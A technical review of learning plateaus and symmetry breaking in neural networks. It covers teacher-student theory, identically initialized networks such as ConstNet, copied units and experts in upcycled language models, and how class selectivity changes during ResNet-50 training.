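The last two columns treat δ₀ as normally distributed, which is correct for two student and two teacher units. For one seed in twenty, δ₀ is less than a sixteenth of its typical size, and the network stays on the plateau for an extra 2.8τ or more. This spread is the same for every N, so it matters most in small networks. With 784 inputs, the slow seeds take more than 2.7 times as long as the fast ones.

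Yoshida and Okada solved their equations from 100 random starts for N = 100,000 and for N = 10 million. The plateau was slightly longer in the larger network, as expected from the formula, which predicts an extra 2.3τ. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* reports the same logarithmic growth. To display a long plateau, it uses starting overlaps typical of a trillion features per image position, for which the formula gives 13τ. When the student's filter is the same size as the teacher's, the solution itself has the reflection symmetry, so the symmetry doesn't have to break and the delay disappears.

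The size of the initial weights matters too. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, adapt a formula that Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler derived heuristically in 1996:

plateau length = τ · (D + ½ ln N − ½ ln σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the student's initial weights and D is a constant of order one. The term ½ ln N is the same as ln √N. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 adds 4.6τ, as much as multiplying the number of inputs by 10,000, because smaller weights give smaller initial overlaps.

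Extra student units can also lengthen the plateau. Richert and colleagues found that its length was proportional to the number of student units. They had divided the output by this number, which slows the learning of each unit by the same factor. Raising the learning rate to compensate made the loss curves coincide.

In wide networks, δ may not grow exponentially. Zhou and colleagues found that the student in such a network first learns the simpler parts of the teacher's function, and then a higher-order term of the activation function drives specialization. They call the order of this term the specialization exponent. If the exponent is three, δ grows at a rate proportional to δ² in the simplest, noise-free case. The escape time is then τ(√N − 1/ε), which is 26τ for 784 inputs and 998τ for a million. A wide network could therefore spend much longer without distinct roles than the table indicates.

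### How the data can hide or remove the plateau

Yoshida and Okada asked why plateaus rarely appeared in modern practice when theory made them seem inevitable. They trained small ReLU classifiers on two standard data sets, with 100 random starts for each. In IRIS, the network has to name a flower's species from four measurements, and in MNIST it has to identify handwritten digits from images. The loss showed clear plateaus on IRIS and none on MNIST.

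The two classifiers had different sizes, so Yoshida and Okada also trained one student architecture, with two hidden units, on inputs from the data sets and labels from a teacher. The loss curves again differed sharply, so neither the real labels nor the width of the network can fully explain the difference.

The number of inputs can't explain the contrast either. For the four inputs of IRIS, ln(0.5 × √4) is zero, so the escape formula predicts no plateau, while for MNIST it predicts a plateau of 2.6τ. The experiment showed the opposite, although a theory of large networks isn't reliable for four inputs.

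Yoshida and Okada therefore extended the equations to correlated inputs whose variance differs across directions. The overlaps become covariances between the units' weighted sums, and the inputs affect the dynamics only through the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The mean and spread of these eigenvalues affect the plateau differently.

#### Small inputs

When all the eigenvalues equal the same number μ, reducing μ makes the plateau longer and lower. One can calculate the height for two students and two perpendicular teacher vectors of length one. With the definition of error from the first section, the error on the plateau is

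(2/π) · [arcsin(μ/(1 + μ)) − 2 arcsin(μ/(2 + 2μ))],

and the first term alone is the error of a student whose weights are all zero. For μ = 1, the plateau lies at 3.5 percent of that initial error. Yoshida and Okada give average eigenvalues of about 15.9 for IRIS and 0.112 for MNIST. If all eigenvalues had those values, the plateau would lie at 20 percent of the initial error for IRIS and 0.13 percent for MNIST.

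The plateau is so low for small inputs because the activation function is almost a straight line near zero. The teacher's output is then close to a linear function of the input, which the students can fit with their common direction alone. Almost no error remains for specialization to remove, so the final drop would not be visible on an ordinary plot of the loss.

The comparison is rough because the theory assumes inputs with zero mean, and the value of 15.9 is the average squared measurement, which includes the average size of the flowers as well as the variation between them. The variance of the iris measurements averages only about 1.1, which would put the plateau at 4 percent, still about 30 times the estimate for MNIST.

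Smaller inputs also slow learning. In a linear network, halving μ exactly doubles the training time. In the nonlinear student, it more than doubles the length of the plateau, so low plateaus are also long. Yoshida and Okada therefore dispute the claim that MNIST has no plateau. The loss curves might contain one that is long and low, in which case a network could finish ordinary training without leaving it.

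#### Unequal eigenvalues

Spreading out the eigenvalues, by contrast, shortens the plateau. Yoshida and Okada kept the average eigenvalue at 1 but gave half of the directions a larger variance and half a smaller one, and the plateau got shorter as the gap between the two variances grew.

Worschech and Rosenow's formula for the escape time shows why. For small learning rates, an average eigenvalue of 1 and perpendicular teacher vectors, it becomes

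τ = (π/2η) · √(2M − 1) · (2M + 1)^(3/2) / μ₂,

where η is the learning rate, M is the number of units in both student and teacher, and μ₂ is the average squared eigenvalue. If half the eigenvalues are 0 and half are 2, μ₂ is 2, so τ is half as long as with equal eigenvalues. Two distinct values with equal shares can't shorten it further.

Real data have many more distinct eigenvalues, and these often follow a power law, with a few large ones and a long tail of small ones. Worschech and Rosenow set the l-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/l^(1+β). When there are many distinct eigenvalues, μ₂ grows in proportion to their number. In a simulation with two units and 1,024 inputs, the plateau shortened as they added distinct eigenvalues, and eventually disappeared.

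They estimate that β is about 0.3 for CIFAR-5m, a large collection of small images. With 1,024 distinct eigenvalues, this gives μ₂ ≈ 108, so the escape time τ is about 108 times shorter than for inputs with equal variances.

The initial differences between units are also larger. In Yoshida and Okada's calculation, the variance of the initial overlaps is μ₂/N. When the average eigenvalue is 1, N/μ₂ is the participation ratio of the inputs, the count of effective dimensions introduced in the previous section, so the escape formula should use it in place of N. For the CIFAR-5m exponent, 1,024 inputs have about 9.5 effective dimensions, and the typical initial difference rises from 0.03 to 0.32.

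For two units and a learning rate of 0.1, escaping the plateau takes about 860,000 examples if the inputs have equal variances. With the image-like spectrum, the same estimate gives little more than 1,000, but the approximation no longer holds because it requires a small initial difference between the units. Here they are clearly unequal from the start, so training has no time to bring them to a common plateau.

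The later part of the loss curve also changes. With equal eigenvalues, the error falls exponentially once the units have specialized, but Worschech and Rosenow found that with a power-law spectrum it falls as t^(−β/(1+β)). For β = 0.3, halving the error takes about 20 times as much training as the network has already had. This gradual decline looks much more like an ordinary training curve than like the sudden drop in the original theory.

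MNIST's eigenvalues are small on average, which favours a long, low plateau, but also very unequal, which favours a short one. Yoshida and Okada examined each effect separately, with one or two distinct eigenvalues, so their results don't show which explanation is right for MNIST.

Architecture can weaken the plateau too. Yoshida and Okada cite earlier work in which networks with several outputs had weaker plateaus. They also cite work in which skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, removed the underlying symmetric points. Modern networks often have both multiple outputs and skip connections. In deeper networks, the layers may also specialize at different times. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning*, layers further from the input need more data before their units specialize, which would split a single drop into several smaller ones.

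### Initial weights and the outcome of training

The initial weights can affect whether units specialize at all, not just when. Goldt and colleagues had trained students with five hidden units on a teacher with two, and found that the result depended on the activation function. Students with S-shaped units specialized clearly, while in students with ReLU units, every hidden unit ended up overlapping with the teacher units.

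But Goldt and colleagues also used different initial weights for the two types of network, so their comparison did not isolate the activation function. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose the initial weights deliberately and reversed the result. Their ReLU student specialized, and their student with S-shaped units did not.

The equilibrium theory also predicts that ReLU units can specialize. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* finds a specialization transition for ReLU too, though it reports a jump at low temperature, where Afanah and Rosenow find a continuous transition.

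Jarvis and colleagues explain the role of initialization with a linear network that has two hidden units and one output. Let w be a unit's vector of incoming weights and h its outgoing weight. When the learning rate is very small, the same error signal g changes both:

dw/dt = h·g and dh/dt = w·g.

As a result, h² and the squared length of w always change by the same amount, so the imbalance between the layers, λ = h² − |w|², keeps its initial value throughout training.

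When the inputs have equal variances, this imbalance affects a unit's learning speed through √(4s² + λ²), where s is the strength of the relationship still to be learned. If s = 1, the square root is 2 for a balanced unit and 5.4 for a unit with λ = 5. The faster unit can learn the whole relationship before the slower one has learned much, which leaves no error to train the slower unit, so it stays almost inactive. If both units have similar imbalances, each learns part of the relationship.

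Jarvis and colleagues then trained nonlinear students with two hidden units on a teacher with one, and varied the initial outgoing weights. They measured how evenly the two units contributed by the entropy −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is unit i's share of the total. The entropy is 0.69 for two equal shares, 0.33 for shares of 90 and 10 percent, and zero if one unit contributes everything. Unequal initial outgoing weights promoted specialization most strongly, for both ReLU and S-shaped units. The overall size of the weights also affected specialization.

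Unequal weights have low entropy, so these experiments support the claim that low entropy of the weights favours specialization. According to the paper's abstract, high entropy favours it.

The experiment has only one teacher unit, so it tests whether one student unit learns to match it or both do so redundantly. This is narrower than the specialization in Saad and Solla's model, where each student unit matches a different teacher unit.

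Still, the soft committee machine differs from ordinary networks in that all its units have the same fixed outgoing weight. Ordinary networks start with random outgoing weights, and each weight multiplies the updates to its unit's incoming weights. A unit with an outgoing weight of 0.9 initially receives updates nine times as large as a unit with 0.1, if both have the same activation slope. If the outgoing weights have opposite signs, the updates point in opposite directions. Adding more inputs does not shrink these differences, so a real network need not approach a state where all units have equal overlaps.

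Jarvis and colleagues also tested the idea on a β-VAE, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, using images of simple three-dimensional scenes. Smaller initial weights in the first layers and larger ones in the last layer of the encoder, the part that compresses, made each number correspond more closely to a single property of the scene. The reconstruction loss hardly changed, so these networks had nearly the same loss but differed in how far they had specialized. The test used four seeds and one kind of architecture, and they call it preliminary.

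### Reading a loss curve without a plateau

A smooth loss curve doesn't show whether or when the units specialized. They may have specialized so early that no plateau formed, as the power-law calculations suggest for images. They may also have passed through a plateau too low to see, or still be on a low plateau when training stops. The last possibility is serious because even a favoured specialized state can be hard to reach. In simulations for *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, students with random initial weights needed more data than the equilibrium threshold to specialize.

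The absence of a plateau is therefore evidence against the simplest model, which assumes that all inputs have equal variance and all units have equal outgoing weights, conditions that real networks don't meet. A missing plateau doesn't count against the broader claim that units start without assigned roles and acquire them through small initial differences, because the extended equations still predict specialization when the plateau has disappeared.

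This makes the theory harder to test. If it is consistent with both a plateau and a smooth loss curve, the loss alone can't confirm it or rule it out. A plateau may also have causes unrelated to the units' roles, so the evidence has to come from measurements of the units.

If the escape takes only a few thousand examples, a first checkpoint after one full pass through the data will be too late to capture it. Plotting the loss on a logarithmic scale can reveal a plateau at a fraction of a percent of the initial error. One could also test the eigenvalue explanation by rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in every direction, while keeping their average variance and the teacher's role structure the same. If unequal eigenvalues had removed the plateau, it should come back.

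## What happens when a network starts with identical units?

Blumenfeld and colleagues trained image classifiers in which all the units of a layer start out identical, whereas an ordinary network starts with random weights. Their experiments are the closest real training comes to an exactly symmetric phase. The theory predicts that such a network stays symmetric unless something disturbs it, and that a tiny disturbance is enough to end the symmetry.

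### Why identical units stay identical

Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights always get the same update, because gradient descent computes each update from those weights, the input and the output error. So more data or a higher learning rate can't separate them. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives the simplest case, a network whose weights all start at zero.

Units with equal incoming weights can still separate if their outgoing weights differ. Blumenfeld and colleagues tested this on MNIST using a network with one hidden layer, where groups of units started with the same incoming weights but random outgoing ones. The test error still rose as the number of distinct units fell, and adding copies was sometimes worse than leaving them out. Adding a little independent noise to the initial weights removed most of the extra error.

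### ConstNet

For a harder test, they built ConstNet, a variant of a standard image classifier with skip connections. Each unit in a convolutional layer is a filter, and its output is called a channel. ConstNet's first layer averages the image's three colours, so every channel holds the same grey picture. The later convolutions start at zero and add nothing, so the skip connections carry the copies forward. Wherever the network gets wider, each new channel starts as the average of the old ones. The network has about 17 million parameters and up to 640 channels in a layer, but before training, all of a layer's channels are identical.

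In exact arithmetic, these channels could never separate. But computers round each sum to a fixed number of digits, so a sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in parallel, and the order can vary, so identical units can receive slightly different updates. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, also creates differences. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 300 epochs (passes through the training images).

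| Initial state of ConstNet | Source of differences during training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | GPU rounding | 95.40% |
| Identical units | GPU rounding | 95.37% |
| Identical units | GPU rounding and 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| Identical units | None (deterministic arithmetic) | 24.79% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The deterministic network does somewhat better because a layer of identical units can still compute what a single unit can.

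Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are around one part in ten million. By the escape formula in the previous section, a difference of that size takes 15.4τ to grow to 0.5, about six times as long as the typical random difference takes with 784 inputs. The formula comes from a much simpler network, but it shows how exponential growth can make such a small disturbance enough to separate identical units.

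Networks that started with identical units were usually a few epochs behind, and some stayed at 10 percent accuracy for a random number of epochs before their units separated. When training lasted only 200 epochs, the units separated too late for a full recovery in a third of the runs on one GPU model. On another GPU model, more than half of the runs ended below 80 percent accuracy.

These stalls resemble the predicted plateau, since accuracy is flat and the waiting time depends on chance, but the match is imperfect. In the theory, the error stops falling only after the identical units have learned everything they can learn together. For ConstNet, that should give about 25 percent accuracy, so a run stuck at 10 percent probably has a further problem, perhaps the weights that start at zero.

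With 16-bit numbers, which have much larger rounding errors, accuracy reached only 39 percent without dropout. A likely reason is that coarse rounding also erases small differences before they can grow. Dropout alone, with deterministic arithmetic, gave about 93 percent. Blumenfeld and colleagues traced the shortfall to the first layer, which had no dropout, so its units stayed identical. Applying dropout to every layer eliminated it.

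### Forward correlation and effective width

They tracked the separation using the average cosine between the weight vectors of all pairs of units in a layer, which they call the forward correlation, C_f. The cosine is undefined when all the weights are zero, so they set C_f to 1 in that case.

ConstNet's forward correlation starts at 1 with identical units and near 0 with random weights. During training, the two versions converged to similar values in almost every layer. The final value is therefore little help in telling whether a network began with identical units, which is another reason to measure checkpoints from early in training.

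Layers also separated in groups over the first three epochs, with layers of the same width following similar curves that differed from those of other widths. Blumenfeld and colleagues suspect that the averaging steps between widths cause this grouping, because averaging removes differences between channels. They also suspect that a network with many such groups might fail to train.

They convert the forward correlation into an "effective width", 1 + (n − 1)√(1 − C_f²), where n is the number of units. This is 1 for identical units and n for perpendicular ones, but it can be large even when units are similar, so it works better as an index of dissimilarity than as a count of independent units. If 640 units all have cosines of 0.9 with one another, the effective width is about 280, while the participation ratio of their normalized weight vectors is only 1.2.

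### LeakyNet

A second network, LeakyNet, tests what averaging does. It has no skip connections and uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. With suitable weights, pairs of layers then change only the sign of their input.

Each of 13 convolutional layers can start as an identity layer, which passes on every channel separately, or as an averaging layer, which sets every output channel to the mean of all the input channels. Both give the same output when the channels are identical. Once small differences appear between channels, an identity layer preserves them, but an averaging layer replaces them with their mean, which is the same in every channel. If n differences are independent, their mean is about 1/√n as large as a typical difference, or a tenth as large for 100 channels.

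| Averaging layers out of 13 | Test accuracy | Highest forward correlation in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 94.3% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 87.9% | 1.00 |
| 7 | 44.9% | 1.00 |
| 13 | 29.8% | 1.00 |

With random weights, the same network reached 95.6 percent. Blending some of the identity into the averaging layers made training work again, and all the blends tested did about equally well. So in a deep network, a source of noise is not enough, because the differences it creates also have to reach other layers. Saad and Solla's model doesn't have this requirement because it trains only one layer.

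ConstNet and LeakyNet support the prediction that exact symmetry is unstable, at least where differences can spread. But ordinary training does not start at the symmetric point, and these experiments give no evidence that it passes through that point. Avoiding this point also does not require randomness. In *ZerO Initialization*, Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021) trained image classifiers from a fixed pattern of zeros and ones, up to a scaling factor. They used identity and Hadamard matrices, whose rows are perpendicular, so units can differ from the start.

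### Copied units in language models

Researchers create exact copies of units when they enlarge a partly trained language model. Copying every unit in a layer and halving the outgoing weights doubles the layer's width without changing the model's output. The larger model keeps what the smaller one learned, but the units in the widened layer come in identical pairs.

*SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that two common optimizers, AdamW and Muon, don't separate such pairs. Both use a running average of past gradients to turn gradients into weight changes, so two copies with the same average get the same update. Resetting the average for only one copy makes their updates differ. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this led to faster recovery and a lower final loss.

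Their results also suggest that plain copies separate to some extent in practice. Doubling the inner width of the model's layers by plain copying gave a final loss of 2.328, compared with 2.367 for the original model and 2.310 for a large model trained from scratch. Copying therefore achieved about two thirds of the large model's improvement over the original, whereas copies that stayed identical should have added very little.

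*Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) measured the separation directly in three language models that had been doubled in width. The cosine similarity between copied halves of the weight matrices started at 1 and fell in most layers during training. Adding noise at the start helped little. The researchers suspect that dropout broke the symmetry, but GPU rounding could also have broken it, as in ConstNet.

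Slow separation may still raise the loss early in training. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) compares this copying method with one called SZP, which breaks the symmetry at the start. In a model enlarged to 287 million parameters, the early loss was 4.18 with copying and 3.14 with SZP. By the end of training, the losses were 1.69 and 1.67. The paper attributes the gap to symmetry. The gap narrowed gradually, which fits that explanation, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

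### Copied experts

Whole layers can also start out identical. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a transformer's feedforward layers, which process each token separately, with several parallel versions called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, often two. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) builds such a model from an ordinary trained transformer by making each expert a copy of the feedforward layer it replaces and giving the router random weights. The identical experts receive different tokens, so their updates differ from the first training step onward.

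At first, however, the router has little to learn from, because choosing between experts that all give the same answer doesn't affect the prediction. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) works through a simplified case with two linear experts, in which the output doesn't depend on the router's weights as long as the experts are equal. A small difference between the experts lets the router start learning. Once it sends them different kinds of tokens, they can become more different.

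In *Skywork-MoE*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tracked the similarity of eight experts over 300 billion tokens of training. Similarity fell throughout in the models whose experts started as copies and stayed at zero in a model trained from random weights, which ended with the lowest loss. Among the models that started with copies, the one whose experts stayed most alike performed worst, but similarity may not be the cause. That model also had the lowest learning rate, which keeps copies alike and slows learning.

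How far the copies separate varies widely. *DeRS* (2025) reports that trained experts still had extremely high cosine similarity to one another and to the original layer. According to *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), copies separate less easily the longer the original model was trained, because their weights are already close to a good solution. The paper bases this explanation on loss curves rather than measured similarity.

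Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, may be an example of copies that moved much further apart. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports cosines of mostly 0.2 to 0.4 between its experts, and about 0.6 between each expert and the corresponding layer of Mistral, an ordinary model. If every expert had started as a copy of that layer and moved in an unrelated direction, the cosine between experts would be 0.6², or 0.36, within the observed range. Mixtral's developers have not made public how they trained it, but these numbers are consistent with experts that started as copies.

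In DeepSeek and Grok, which started from random weights, the cosines are close to zero. That does not prove that the experts do different things, because the comparison matches hidden units by position, and two experts could contain the same units in a different order. *Router Upcycling* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the experts' outputs, and finds that a different router design lowered their similarity by about 4 percent in two of the deepest layers.

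Changing the copies before training has a larger effect on performance. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) gave new random weights to half of the hidden units in each expert, choosing the units separately for each one. Two experts then share about a quarter of their original units, so their initial cosine is roughly 0.25 instead of 1. The table shows average scores on 12 language tasks for models with eight experts after 500 billion tokens.

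| How the experts start | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole model random | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the units re-initialized | 40.3 |
| All expert units re-initialized | 38.9 |

Too much difference can thus destroy useful knowledge. Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SPRI*, found the same in a speech translation model trained on limited data. When they re-initialized part of each expert, diversity reached 99.99 percent on their measure, but the translation score was 18.85, below the 19.66 that the ordinary model scored after the same training. Their own method kept the initial model closer to the original. Its diversity was lower, at 88 percent, but it scored 22.24.

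Nakamura and colleagues also examined which experts processed which text, a form of role score. In the model with exact copies, the router always chose the same two experts and used most of the others little or not at all. When they penalized uneven use in each layer separately, the router spread all kinds of text almost evenly across the experts, except in the last layer. Neither pattern is specialization, but when they re-initialized half the units, some experts mainly processed Japanese and others English or computer code.

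Copied experts can therefore lack clear roles for far longer than ConstNet's units stay identical. This is probably because ConstNet performs very badly until its units separate, while copied experts already predict text well, so much less error pushes them apart.

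## How does unit selectivity change as a convolutional network trains?

Ordinary image classifiers start from random weights, so their units differ from the beginning. The open question is when those units acquire roles. Researchers often track this with class selectivity, a score for how strongly a unit prefers one class of image. The most detailed measurements over training come from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its selectivity rose sharply within the first epoch and then fell again in most layers, whereas the theory predicts a delay followed by a lasting rise.

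### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the index from neuroscience. One shows the network many images of each class and averages the unit's activation within each class. In the form that later work uses, the index is

(μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max + ε),

where μ_max is the unit's average for the class it responds to most, μ_−max is its average over all the other classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when a unit never responds.

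Suppose a unit's average activation is 6 for zebras, 4 for horses, 2 for dogs, 1 for ships and 1 for trucks. The average across the four classes other than zebras is 2, so the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. An index of 0.5 means that the unit's average activation for its top class is three times its average for the other classes. The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

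The numerator corresponds to the theory's Δ, but selectivity is a role score, not an overlap. It is computed from activity on labelled images, not from comparing weight vectors, and the roles are classes that the data set's makers chose. Unlike a teacher's hidden units, from which the labels are built, these classes don't determine what a hidden unit should detect. A unit that detects fur may have a clear function and still score low, because many classes have fur.

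The selectivity score also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to ten dog breeds and to nothing else scores 0.98, almost the same as a unit that responds to only one breed. A unit that responds equally to half of the classes and not to the rest scores only 0.33, even though it divides the images as cleanly as any unit could.

### The puzzle of unnecessary selectivity

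To test whether selective units matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the test loss rose. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

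They also found that batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity within a batch and usually helps training, made units less selective. Each unit nevertheless carried more information about class, because more units responded to several classes to different degrees.

Removing one unit at a time can miss jobs that several units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training, by minimizing

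classification loss − α × (average selectivity).

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of around 2 percent. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

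The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations in each layer. These had become less selective too. Networks evidently learn selective units without needing them, at least at the end of training, and neither paper explained why.

### Selectivity in ResNet-50

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the reason by examining how networks train. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with skip connections, on ImageNet for 90 epochs and computed the index for its channels after every epoch. The network has four successive modules, numbered 4 to 7 from input to output.

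Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It then fell quickly in modules 4, 5 and 6 over the next three to five epochs before gradually leveling off. In module 7 it stayed high.

A second series of checkpoints, saved every 1,000 batches, showed that the rise occurred within the first 2,000 batches, or about a fifth of the first epoch at 128 images per batch. A study with one checkpoint per epoch would have missed the rise, because selectivity would already have been high at its first trained checkpoint.

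The steady levels were about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6 and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. At 0.7, a unit's average response to the class it responds to most is nearly six times its average response to the others, and at 0.2 it is only one and a half times. Chance could account for some of the 0.2, because Ranadive and colleagues used a validation set with 50 images per class. If a unit ignores class but its response varies between images with a standard deviation of half its mean, the highest of its 1,000 class averages will still be about 23 percent above its mean, which gives an index of 0.10. This bias should change less between checkpoints, so the rise and fall during training are more informative than the levels.

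The smaller networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 settled at about the same levels, but the early rise appeared only in modules 6 and 7. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that having fewer layers and channels may explain this. In module 4, ResNet-50 has 256 channels per layer, compared with 64 in the smaller networks. An early rise in selectivity near the input is therefore not a general feature of convolutional networks, or even of ResNets.

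### Removing selective units during training

Ranadive and colleagues then disabled increasing numbers of channels in one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order. They rescaled accuracy at each epoch to compare weak early networks with strong later ones, and summarized each run by the area under its accuracy curve.

In modules 4 and 6, removing selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than in later ones. The effect was strongest in module 6 and unclear in module 5. Removing random channels did about the same damage throughout. Selective channels in these modules therefore seem to matter more while selectivity is high.

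But in all three modules, removing random channels did more damage than removing the most selective ones at every epoch, including the peak. Module 7 was the only module where removing the most selective channels did more damage, and this was true throughout training.

One possible reason is that the index is a ratio. A channel with averages of 0.003 and 0.001 scores the same 0.5 as one with averages of 3 and 1, though removing it would probably affect the network much less. Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fits this explanation, because its more selective units tended to have smaller weights. The change over time also has a simpler explanation. When most channels in a module are selective, the top-ranked channels differ less from a random sample, so removing either group should give more similar results whether or not selectivity is useful.

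### Suppressing selectivity

The stronger evidence comes from Leavitt and Morcos's penalty, which Ranadive and colleagues applied to modules 4 to 6 at different times.

| Penalty on selectivity | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| α = −1 from epoch 0 | Little difference |
| α = −20 from epoch 0 | Much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| α = −20 for the first four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by epoch 20 |
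| α = −20 from epoch 5 | Almost the same |

Delaying the selectivity penalty until epoch 1 was enough to avoid the harm. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the first epoch is critical and that early selectivity is necessary for successful training. They see the selective units in a trained network's earlier layers as leftovers from that period. This would solve the puzzle, since earlier experiments had mostly removed units after training or penalized selectivity at a constant strength.

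The timing effect is clear, but it may not be specific to selectivity. A network that guesses uniformly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. With α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds a penalty of 6, so at the start of training the penalty is nearly as large as the classification loss. Any penalty of that size could disrupt a network that has not yet learned anything. A control with an equally strong but unrelated penalty would test whether the effect depends on selectivity or only on the size of the penalty.

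There are two other reasons for caution. First, rewarding selectivity in the early epochs also lowered accuracy, even at α = 1. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that the network already learns roughly the right amount of selectivity, but it would also be expected if early interference is harmful in general. Both rewarding and penalising selectivity made the network predict a few classes too often during the first epochs. Second, penalising selectivity from epoch 0 was also harmful in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, although modules 4 and 5 of those networks have no early rise in selectivity to suppress. This isn't decisive, because module 6 does have an early rise.

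The early burst of selectivity is also "critical" only in a limited sense, because a network that misses it can catch up by epoch 20, once the penalty ends. Selectivity may speed up early learning without being necessary for it.

### A nearly linear start

Layers near the input learn to recognize classes even though later layers could do it better. Ranadive and colleagues propose that this happens because a network with random weights is close to linear, so extra layers add little that a single layer couldn't compute. All layers then learn crude class detectors together, and the skip connections carry the early layers' detections to the output. As the network becomes less linear, the later layers develop better solutions, and the early layers can learn other features.

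The paper's evidence is the similarity between layers, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares which images two layers represent as alike, and it equals 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. The similarity between module 4 and the last layers was high in the first few epochs, then dropped to a low level at about the time selectivity fell.

The timing fits this account, but CKA tests linearity only indirectly. Skip connections copy each layer's input forward, so two layers can be similar because the layers between them have added little so far. A linear layer can also lower CKA by stretching some directions more than others. Fitting the network's output with a linear function of the pixels at each checkpoint would test linearity directly. Ranadive and colleagues present the account as speculation.

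It does agree with one part of the theory. In Saad and Solla's model, the units also first learn the best linear direction, and there is only one because the network has one output. A classifier with 1,000 outputs has a different best direction for each class, so its units could come to prefer different classes during the linear stage, before anything like the escape from a plateau. If so, early class selectivity can happen without the specialization the theory describes.

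### Detectors for objects and edges

Units can also be selective for things other than class. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested units against 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, using images in which people had outlined each concept. For each unit, they marked the regions that produced its highest 0.5 percent of activations, then divided the area these regions shared with a concept's outlines by the total area covered by either. They counted a unit as a detector if this score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but they report that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks.

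In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 batches of 256 images, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million scene photographs it was learning to classify. Units did not become texture or material detectors first. This layer is closest to ResNet-50's module 7, where selectivity also rose without falling back, so the AlexNet result doesn't show whether units in earlier layers change roles.

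Bau and colleagues also showed that roles belong to individual units. When they replaced the layer's 256 outputs with a random rotation of them, which preserves all the information, the number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80 percent. They applied the rotation only to the trained network, but the same test would be valuable on early checkpoints. If the theory of wide networks is right, rotation should barely reduce the number of concepts before specialization and reduce it greatly afterward.

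A recent measurement in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, shows how much the choice of role matters. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed striped patterns at 36 angles to successive checkpoints of a large OpenCLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. They counted the units that preferred one angle more strongly than expected by chance. Layers near the input reached their final orientation selectivity very early in training. By the end, the number of selective units was higher than in an untrained network in the early and middle layers, and lower in the deep layers.

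This confirms that selectivity can fall during training, in a different architecture and for a different feature. But the pattern across depth is the reverse of Ranadive and colleagues' result, because deep layers stay selective for classes and lose selectivity for angles. Orientation selectivity also fell gradually, without a sharp drop after the first epoch. Untrained deep layers had more orientation-selective units than trained ones, so this selectivity doesn't require learning.

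### What happened to the plateau?

The theory's second sign was a period in which no unit has a role of its own, but ResNet-50 shows no such period. Selectivity had already risen after 2,000 batches, while accuracy was still low. Any symmetric stage must have been short enough to fit between checkpoints. That is possible, since the first checkpoint came after 128,000 images, far more than the estimated number a two-unit network with image-like inputs needs to escape the symmetric stage. However, scaling that estimate up to ResNet-50 would be guesswork.

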